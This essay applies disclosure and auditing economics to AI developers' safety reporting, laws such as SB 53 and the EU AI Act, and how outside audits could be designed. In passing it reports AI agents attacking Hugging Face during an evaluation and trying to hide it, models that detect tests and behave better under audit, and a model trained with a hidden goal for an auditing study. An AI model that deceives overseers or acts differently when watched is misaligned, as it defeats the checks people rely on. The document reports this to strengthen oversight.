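Suppose three developers devote 2%, 5% and 8% of their research computing power to alignment. Outsiders know the three figures but not which developer each belongs to. Each developer can prove its figure at no cost, and each wants to look as committed as possible.

If all three keep quiet, outsiders will credit each of them with the average, 5%. The company at 8% looks better if it proves its figure, so it will prove it. The other two now average 3.5%, so the company at 5% also gains by proving its figure. Outsiders then know that the last company is at 2%, whether it says anything or not. Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman made the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

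AI developers have not behaved this way. When the Future of Life Institute asked how large their technical safety teams were, only Z.ai gave a number. So at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong.

It is doubtful that a developer can prove the figure it reports for its safety effort. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when claims can't be checked and making them has no direct consequences for the speaker. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Suppose a developer's safety effort lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants outsiders to think it is 10 points higher than it is. The developer can't credibly announce an exact number, because outsiders would expect it to exaggerate. The most it can credibly convey is whether its effort is above or below 30.

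To see why, suppose outsiders who hear "low" guess 15, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "high" guess 65. A developer at exactly 30 wants them to believe 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no preference between the two words. Developers below 30 prefer "low" and developers above 30 prefer "high", so outsiders can believe both words. But if the developer wanted outsiders to overestimate it by 25 points or more, they could learn nothing from what it said. This is true of a company that wants to look as safe as possible.

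Outsiders may also be unsure whether the developer has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a company with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Suppose a developer's alignment share is equally likely to be 2%, 5% or 8%, and there is an even chance that it has never worked out the figure. If it knows that its share is 5% or 8%, it will disclose the figure and prove it. If it says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a 2% share or has no figure, and their best estimate is 4.25%. That is more than twice the true share of a developer at 2%. If there were only a 10% chance that the developer had no figure, the estimate would fall to 2.75%.

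In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm has the information, but a real developer that expects an embarrassing answer can choose not to do the calculation. Anthropic says it is hard to tell how much AI speeds up its research. That is probably true, but a company that had never tried to find out would tell outsiders the same thing.

People are also less suspicious of withheld information than they should be. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin gave one player a secret number from 1 to 5. That player could reveal it truthfully or withhold it, and then another player guessed it. Players often withheld low numbers, but the guessers didn't suspect this enough, so they guessed too high on average. If people make this mistake in a simple game, voters will probably also make it when AI companies withhold information.

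A reporting law could help with all of these problems. It could require companies to measure something, so that they could no longer plead ignorance, and to publish the results in a standard form, so that outsiders would notice if any were missing. It could also punish false statements, if someone could discover that they were false.

### Making it worthwhile to confess

A company is reluctant to report its own violation if the report will only bring a fine. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a solution in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a regulator detects one violation in ten and fines the violator $10 million, so the expected fine is $1 million. If the regulator instead charges companies that report themselves slightly less than $1 million, violators will prefer to report. Breaking the rule is hardly more attractive than before, but the regulator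 learns about the nine violations in ten it would have missed and saves the cost of investigating violations that companies report.

The discount works only because a company that stays silent risks the full fine. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that American facilities were more likely to report their own environmental violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Leniency therefore seems to work best alongside inspections rather than in place of them.

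For AI, prompt reporting could also help other developers, who may be running similar agents with similar weaknesses. A warning in the first week could prevent a second accident.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law to impose reporting duties specifically on the developers of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act closely follows it. The European Union's AI Act covers more companies, and a voluntary Code of Practice details how developers can comply. The table lists the main duties for the largest developers.

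| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What they report | Safety framework, risk assessments of new models, critical incidents | Much the same, plus who owns the company | Safety framework, report on each model, serious incidents |
| To whom | The public; incidents and internal risks go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |
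| How often | Framework reviewed yearly; a report with each new model; incidents within 15 days | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Internal use | Yes, with a summary every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Yes, on the Californian pattern | Partly, because the main duties depend on putting a model on the market |
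| Who may check | The attorney general can sue, but there are no routine inspections | The attorney general and the new office | The Commission can demand documents and test models itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They have to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If they change the framework significantly, they have to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

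This partly solves the problem of the movable milestone. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly, and it breaks the law if it ignores the version in force. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Safety claims are therefore no longer quite cheap talk. But developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security, and the public can't check whether a redaction was justified.

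Under California's law, critical incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. However, they tried to hide what they had done, and the evaluation was meant to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

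A developer that wanted to avoid reporting such an incident would have an argument for not doing so. If it did report, the public would not see the report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, since they have less to fear from customers and journalists. From January 2027 the state is to publish an anonymized summary each year, so voters should eventually learn roughly what kinds of incidents happened, though perhaps not at which company.

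European officials receive more information and can do more with it. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code's safety chapter gives the AI Office a report explaining what tests it ran, how well the safeguards work and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looks for evaluators early enough and can't find any who are qualified. A company that didn't look very hard could try to use the second exception, although it would have to describe its search to the AI Office.

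Most leading Western developers signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act, but it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

The penalties differ enormously. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million, the Californian maximum for one violation, in about 13 minutes. Three percent of its revenue would be $1.2 billion, or 11 days' worth. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost far more. California can penalize each violation separately, though, and a court's finding that a developer had misled the public would damage its reputation. Whether any of these penalties is enough to deter a developer depends on the chance of getting caught.

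### What none of them asks

None of these laws requires a developer to disclose how much money, staff or computing power it devotes to safety, or to report progress in alignment research.

The EU's rules come closest to revealing how much developers spend on safety. Developers must document how much computing power they used to train a model and, as far as they know, how much energy. This lets the AI Office obtain a total that could be a starting point for calculating safety's share. Under the Code, managers must also give the people responsible for severe risks enough staff, money and computing power, but the developer decides what is enough and does not have to state an amount. Under all three laws, OpenAI's superalignment team could have struggled to get chips without any required report mentioning it, unless the shortage had broken a promise in the company's own framework.

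The laws cover the dangers of automated alignment research better than its progress. California asks developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A developer with thousands of AI agents doing alignment research should therefore consider whether those agents might escape its control, but it does not have to say whether their research is any good.

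Lawmakers had reasons for stopping there, since developers define safety work differently and no one has a good measure of alignment progress. But a law could require developers to report raw quantities, such as chip-hours by project or the requests for computing power that managers refused, without using them to rank anyone.

A duty to obey one's own framework also gives a cautious developer a reason to leave out promises that outsiders could check. A developer that writes "we will give alignment research 10% of our computing power" into its framework breaks the law if it misses the target, but one that writes "we will give alignment research appropriate resources" runs almost no risk. Anthropic prepared a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so it can promise more in the policy than it is legally bound to do.

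The first public dispute over SB 53 was about such wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require extra safeguards against misalignment for such models. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune, that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. An outside group could make this complaint only because OpenAI had to publish its framework. But settling it would require knowing what OpenAI had meant by the rule and what it had found out about the model.

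### Do companies disclose what they promise to?

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the longest record of what AI companies disclose. It scores developers on 100 indicators on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025.

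Much of the early rise came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked the developers to submit reports, and the companies disclosed some information for the first time. This is encouraging because it suggests that a specific request from someone who will publish the answer can produce disclosures that general appeals do not.

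The later fall is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced many indicators and added companies that disclose little, so the average would probably have fallen even if no developer had become more secretive. Still, Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, and the new indicators are unlikely to explain all of that. In the same edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM may have less to lose by being open because it doesn't compete to build the most capable models, but its score shows that a company can disclose most of what the index covers.

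In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly shown they were doing to meet eight commitments made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

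A zero here could mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security and said nothing about it, since companies have good reason to keep quiet about their defenses. This is Dye's problem in a slightly different form, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something bad or has a good reason for its silence. The study is better evidence that voluntary commitments leave outsiders uninformed than that companies break them.

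A promise to publish a document is easier to check. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 and in the months after, 20 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. METR counted 12 that had done so by December 2025. The 12 included all of the best-known American developers, so the commitment probably had some effect, but the eight companies that had not published faced no obvious penalty.

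Publication can also come too late to be useful. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first version had been experimental. SB 53 now requires developers to publish the report no later than they release the model. A customer or an official can check this by comparing the two dates, so this part of the law should work well even if nobody has inside access.

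Reporting laws seem to work best for facts that outsiders can check against something they already know. Outsiders can tell that a report is late or missing, or that this year's framework drops a promise from last year's. They have much more trouble telling whether a risk assessment was careless. For that, they need an inspector or somebody who was there when the company wrote it.

### What employees can safely say

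The best evidence about OpenAI's 20% pledge came from its own staff, and no reporting law then or now would have produced it. Employees know which requests managers refused and which warnings they ignored. The public has to rely on these employees to speak out, but they have a lot to lose because their employer pays them, often largely in shares, and may be able to sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

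In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because these laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group accused the company of recklessness without giving many details. Even when staff do speak, they may leave out details to stay within their confidentiality agreements, and outsiders then can't check what they say.

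SB 53 goes further than ordinary law by protecting employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. It also protects those who report a violation of the act. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported each month on the investigation, and brief their directors every quarter.

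An employee who sues must show that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee considerably, because the company usually has most of the evidence.

But the act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The OpenAI engineers who noticed unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 might not have qualified if their job was to run evaluations rather than manage risk, although other Californian laws protect any employee who reports illegal conduct to the government. The act does not cover contractors, who do much of developers' testing. It also does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing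 a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but that immunity does not cover disclosures to evaluators.

Whistleblower protections differ elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act has none, but the state's general labor law protects former employees and many contractors as well as current staff. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a worker can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But many of the people who know most about these models work in San Francisco, where the directive is much less useful.

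American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not impose a penalty for it, even if it learns of the violation some other way. This is close to Kaplow and Shavell's bargain, applied to individuals. SB 53 offers no equivalent to an AI engineer who accidentally leaves an agent connected to the internet. It protects her for warning about the danger but has no provision for forgiving her own part in it.

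### The dismissals at OpenAI

By the start of October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang helped lead the team that builds safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

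OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to this person to disappear. A week later OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

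OpenAI says it fired the researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which the company says its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said they had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem was not limited to their dealings with an outside evaluator. The company has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

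Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that talking to outside organizations was part of their jobs, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could no longer monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, checked with his managers and believed senior leaders supported the work. All three deny leaking information about designs that are harder to monitor to The Information, and say its article damaged their efforts.

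Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says the company's IT staff failed to remove that access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. Korbak says OpenAI gave its reason for firing him only verbally, with no details of what he was supposed to have said to METR. He had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes he was really fired for those warnings, according to his post in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

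Both accounts fit the known facts. A company whose staff had leaked the design of its next model would investigate phones, refuse to discuss the details and fire the people responsible, and a company that wanted to get rid of troublesome researchers could do the same. The disappearing messages don't show which account is right, since people use them both to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy. Their deletion may also have destroyed evidence that would have helped either side.

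OpenAI has a genuine interest in secrecy. Even Anthropic, which has agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, tells its own staff not to share model architectures with them. But Anthropic's researchers know which subject to avoid. If the three at OpenAI are right that the rules were unclear, OpenAI dismissed people without first making clear what was prohibited. OpenAI says its policies were clear, and it could support this by publishing them without revealing anything about the researchers.

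SB 53 may not help them much. Korbak's warnings to his managers might qualify for protection if he had reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. His conversations with METR would not qualify. A court would therefore have to decide whether the warnings or the conversations led to his dismissal, and the law's requirement of clear and convincing evidence could matter a great deal to that decision. A company can more easily change its explanation later if it has put nothing in writing.

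Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on new models in place until independent oversight existed. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside assessment. The company denied this, and in November it announced deeper access for four outside organizations, which is some evidence in its favor. OpenAI also says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations, including one to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

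Remaining OpenAI employees may become more cautious about speaking up even if the dismissals were justified, because they can't see the evidence either. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares that she would lose if fired. If she thinks speaking up carries a 2% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $100,000. If the dismissals lead her to put the risk at 10%, her expected loss rises to $500,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum penalty for one violation would be only $300,000.

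Such caution could weaken the reporting laws by making false reports much safer to file. Suppose a developer wants to publish a false figure for its safety spending, and 20 employees know the truth. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If fear reduces each person's chance to 1%, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 18%.

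## When does an outside audit reveal real effort?

If employees are afraid to say that a report is false, someone from outside the company has to check it. Researchers have measured how factories, road builders and carmakers responded to outside checks. Some audits exposed neglect and reduced it, while others produced reassuring but inaccurate numbers.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a developer would save an amount S by neglecting safety work that it has a duty to do. An auditor examines the company with probability a, and an audit uncovers the neglect with probability d. If the developer then has to pay a penalty F, complying is at least as cheap as neglect when

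a × d × F ≥ S

The left side is the penalty a neglectful developer should expect on average. This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

Suppose neglect would save a developer $200 million, the chance of an audit is 80%, and an audit uncovers neglect 62.5% of the time. A neglectful developer then has a 50% chance of getting caught, so the penalty must be at least $400 million to deter neglect. If an audit were certain but uncovered neglect only 10% of the time, the penalty would have to be at least $2 billion.

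California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter this developer only if a court could punish it for 400 violations at once. Europe's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, exceeds $400 million for any company with revenue above about $13 billion. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion, a one-in-six chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it if officials imposed the full fine. But officials can fine a company only for breaking a rule, and no current AI law sets a minimum amount of safety effort.

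Delay can also be a penalty. If the same developer loses a quarter of its daily revenue for each day it holds back a new model, a delay of about two weeks costs it $400 million.

### Certain audits, uncertain detection

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. These villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some of them and told them before construction began that auditors would definitely come. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, and surveyors checked local prices and wages, to estimate what each road had really cost.

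About 28% of the reported spending on the main road materials and labor was missing in villages without a promised audit, compared with about 19% in villages with one. The exact levels depend on assumptions about how much material builders normally lose, but the audits clearly helped.

The audits had a limited effect because they rarely led to punishment. Auditors reported problems in 90% of audited villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and badly run tenders, which do not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so their main fear was that the auditors would read out the findings at a public meeting. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, only about 6% of the money was missing. More frequent audits therefore seem to achieve most where a bad result would have consequences for the people being audited.

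Olken also found that relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Officials may have trusted their relatives to work harder, but he found some evidence that they were replacing one kind of corruption with another. An AI developer whose auditor counts chips might similarly cut spending on safety staff instead.

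### Which claims should an auditor check?

Audits are expensive, so a principal has to choose when to use them. Robert Townsend studied this problem, known as costly state verification, in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, a borrower knows how well his business has done, but his lender has to pay to find out. The lender should investigate only if the borrower says he can't repay in full, because he could save money by lying about that.

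When an AI developer can gain by lying about its safety work, it is usually by making the work sound better than it is. A government should therefore concentrate on checking claims that benefit the developer, such as a claim that its safeguards are good enough for a release. It has much less reason to check a developer that admits its safety work is behind schedule and accepts a delay.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that the principal should generally check claims at random instead of checking all of them. Suppose a false claim would save a developer $200 million, the fine is $1 billion, and an audit exposes a false claim 80% of the time. Auditing a quarter of the claims is then enough to remove the expected gain from a false claim, because the expected fine is 25% × 80% × $1 billion, or $200 million.

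The principal should also reward agents whose claims turn out to be true. If a developer that passes an audit gets a benefit worth $250 million, perhaps faster approval of its next model, the government needs to audit only a fifth of the claims. A developer caught lying would pay the fine and also miss out on this benefit.

Leaving whole companies unaudited is riskier in AI than in taxation. A tax office can tolerate a few cheats who misjudge their chances of being caught, but one such AI developer might cause a catastrophe. A government can also audit every leading developer, because there are so few. Random selection is more useful within each company, where an auditor can choose without warning which projects, weeks and test results to examine closely.

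### Who checks the auditor?

An auditor who finds neglect may not report it. In Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the agent can pay a supervisor to hide evidence. To prevent this, the principal must pay the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the agent would pay to suppress it. A developer facing a $400 million fine might pay almost that much for the auditor's silence, so raising the fine also raises the temptation to collude.

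Few auditors would take a bribe like that, since it would be a crime. They are more likely to hide neglect to keep next year's contract. If that contract is worth $5 million to the auditor, a slightly larger reward for proving neglect would outweigh it. However, Tirole assumes that a supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. When the evidence is a matter of judgment, as it often is in AI safety, a large reward might encourage false alarms.

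*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a principal who can use an internal auditor, who is cheap but may collude, and an external auditor, who is honest but expensive. The principal can keep costs down by sending in the external auditor only some of the time. Suppose the first auditor has a $5 million contract and would lose $50 million of future business if exposed. A 20% chance of a second check then costs a dishonest auditor $10 million on average, twice the value of the contract.

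*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested several of these remedies together in Gujarat, India. The experiment covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories, which normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. To prevent cheating, the state already limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant and could revoke their licenses for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

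For about half the plants, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms.

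Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, the regulator threatened to close it or had its utilities cut off over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. So honest audits reduced pollution mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

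Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But the pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

They also warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. Something like this may have happened in China, where a reform assigned an outside firm to run each city's air monitoring stations. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, satellite measurements of pollution dropped at first and then stayed flat, but the stations' readings kept falling. Satellites are less precise but harder to manipulate. A government that assigned auditors to AI developers should therefore rotate them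 and keep repeating some of their checks.

Audits would have to be compulsory too. Around three in ten of the Gujarat plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the results suggest that some especially dirty plants avoided filing under the old system. Under a voluntary arrangement such as the White House accord, a developer that expected a bad report could withdraw.

### Behaving well on test days

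Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors run only once every six days, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, and 7% higher in counties close to the legal limit. Polluters were temporarily cutting their emissions when the monitors were running. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to produce the good readings.

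The problem seems to have continued. Oil & Gas Watch describes a September 2025 report on monitors that run every third day. The report found that soot pollution was 9% higher on the days they were off, but said this did not prove bad behavior at any particular site.

Local governments often control the air pollution monitors in their area, so they can turn them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a way to check whether monitors shut down when officials expect the air to get worse. An auditor could similarly check whether gaps in an AI developer's logs tend to coincide with its riskiest experiments.

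Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognized official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between Volkswagen diesels' emissions in laboratory tests and on the road by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, only after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models.

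AI models can increasingly tell tests apart from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model may learn to do this during training without any engineer intending it, so even an honest developer could give an auditor a model that behaves better during the audit than afterward. Like the researchers in West Virginia, auditors can look at ordinary use, for example by reading records of real work done by a developer's AI agents.

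A company may behave differently during an audit. It could move researchers and chips to safety work for a week and move them back when the auditor leaves. An auditor should therefore be able to examine any week in the past year, and should choose the weeks only after they are over.

### A test that only compliant developers would take

Auditors would have an easier job if neglectful developers chose not to apply for approval. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) identifies when a regulator could make this happen. In the paper's scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and gets a license whose value depends on its system's test results. The regulator sets the terms so that a compliant developer can expect a profit and a non-compliant one cannot expect to recover its fee.

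Suppose the application fee is $10 million, and a system that passes the test gets a license worth $50 million. If a non-compliant system has a 15% chance of passing, its developer can expect $7.5 million on average, which is less than the fee, so applying would lose money. The developer of a compliant system with a 90% chance of passing can expect $45 million before the fee. As with a tax on risk, limited liability doesn't weaken the incentive. The regulator also doesn't need to look inside the system.

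Singh and colleagues tried the idea on two models that identify birds in photographs. The first relied heavily on the background, so it tended to mistake a water bird on land for a land bird. The second had training designed to prevent this. The fee was 15, and a license could be worth at most 250. As test results accumulated, the second model's license reached the maximum value, while the first model's license was never worth enough to cover the fee.

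They also proved that such a scheme cannot work for every rule. Apart from a technical condition about borderline cases, it works only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Checklists often fail this requirement. For example, a rule might allow a chatbot to give wrong answers to at most 10% of questions in English and at most 10% in Hindi. A model that gets none wrong in English and 16% in Hindi breaks the rule, as does a model with the reverse results. But if the developer sends each question to one of the two at random, the combined system gets 8% wrong in each language and passes, even though neither model has improved.

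The regulator could prohibit this mixture, but it would also have to reject an honest developer whose single model gets 8% wrong in both languages, because the test results would look the same. It could instead limit the average error across the two languages. That would remove the advantage of mixing but also let through the model that does badly in Hindi.

A valuable market makes the scheme harder to apply. If passing were worth $5 billion, a non-compliant developer with a 15% chance of passing would pay any fee below $750 million, and a fee above that would keep out small companies, even careful ones. A better test would solve this problem, because if a non-compliant system passed only 1% of the time, a fee of just over $50 million would be enough to deter its developer.

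The scheme also relies on systems behaving the same way during the test and afterward. Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions during official tests, would have willingly paid the fee because it expected to pass. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its model was aligned would pay for the same reason.

### What an AI auditor can measure

The second check worked well in Gujarat because engineers could return to the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure the same pollutants. There is no agreed way to measure alignment, so two auditors could disagree in good faith about whether a model would remain honest once it became much more capable. A regulator therefore can't pay them for accuracy as the Gujarat researchers did.

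But a second auditor can repeat many other parts of an AI audit.

| Developer's claim | How a second auditor could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "We used 5% of our research computing power for alignment" | Recount a random sample of the computing logs | Whether the research was any good |
| "We tested the model before release" | Find the original records and run the test again | Whether the model recognized the test |
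| "Our monitor catches dangerous actions" | Insert known dangerous actions and count how many it catches | Whether it would catch unfamiliar ones |
| "Our model is aligned" | Repeat the available tests and compare the auditors' reasoning | How the model will behave in situations nobody has tested |

Auditors can confirm inputs and procedures much more easily than results, but even that requires better access than most auditors have today. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors depend heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

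They recommend that auditors see how a company allocates its computing power, and that they choose their own measures of safety instead of just confirming the company's. An audit's conclusions should also expire when the system changes enough to undermine them. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could provide some of the oversight that the engineers provided in Gujarat.

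When nobody can repeat a measurement, the principal can plant a problem and see whether the auditor reports it. David Rahman analyzed this approach in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). In a similar test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

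A regulator could give every auditor a few models with planted flaws each year, mixed in with ordinary ones, and publish the results. An auditor that missed most of the planted flaws would be a poor choice for examining a real system. Even an auditor that found them all might miss flaws that arise naturally, which could be harder to find.

### Are audits just box-ticking?

Skeptics can argue that if auditors mostly check inputs and procedures, developers will learn to make those look convincing. A company could hold every required meeting and sign every risk assessment without becoming any safer. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, warn that they could turn into a "checkbox exercise". The Indonesian auditors filled their reports with procedural faults, yet about a fifth of the money was still missing.

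A worthless audit could also be worse than none if it makes other people less watchful. Olken had also invited villagers in some places to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which made little difference on average. But in *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that involving villagers greatly reduced missing spending where there was no audit and had no effect where there was one. Journalists and employees might similarly watch an AI developer less closely once an auditor has approved it.

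Yet the paperwork in Indonesia was informative. Auditors scored each village on its administration and on the road itself. Villages whose administrative score was one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less money missing. The road score had no clear relationship with missing money. These villages had known auditors were coming and had time to put their records in order. Bad paperwork would have helped an investigator decide where to look next, though it did not prove theft.

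Inputs are also a large part of what the public wants to verify, because a developer neglects safety partly to save money, chips and time. If an auditor can confirm that a company used these resources for safety research, the company has lost much of what it would have gained from neglect. It could still do useless research, but that would use as many resources as useful research.

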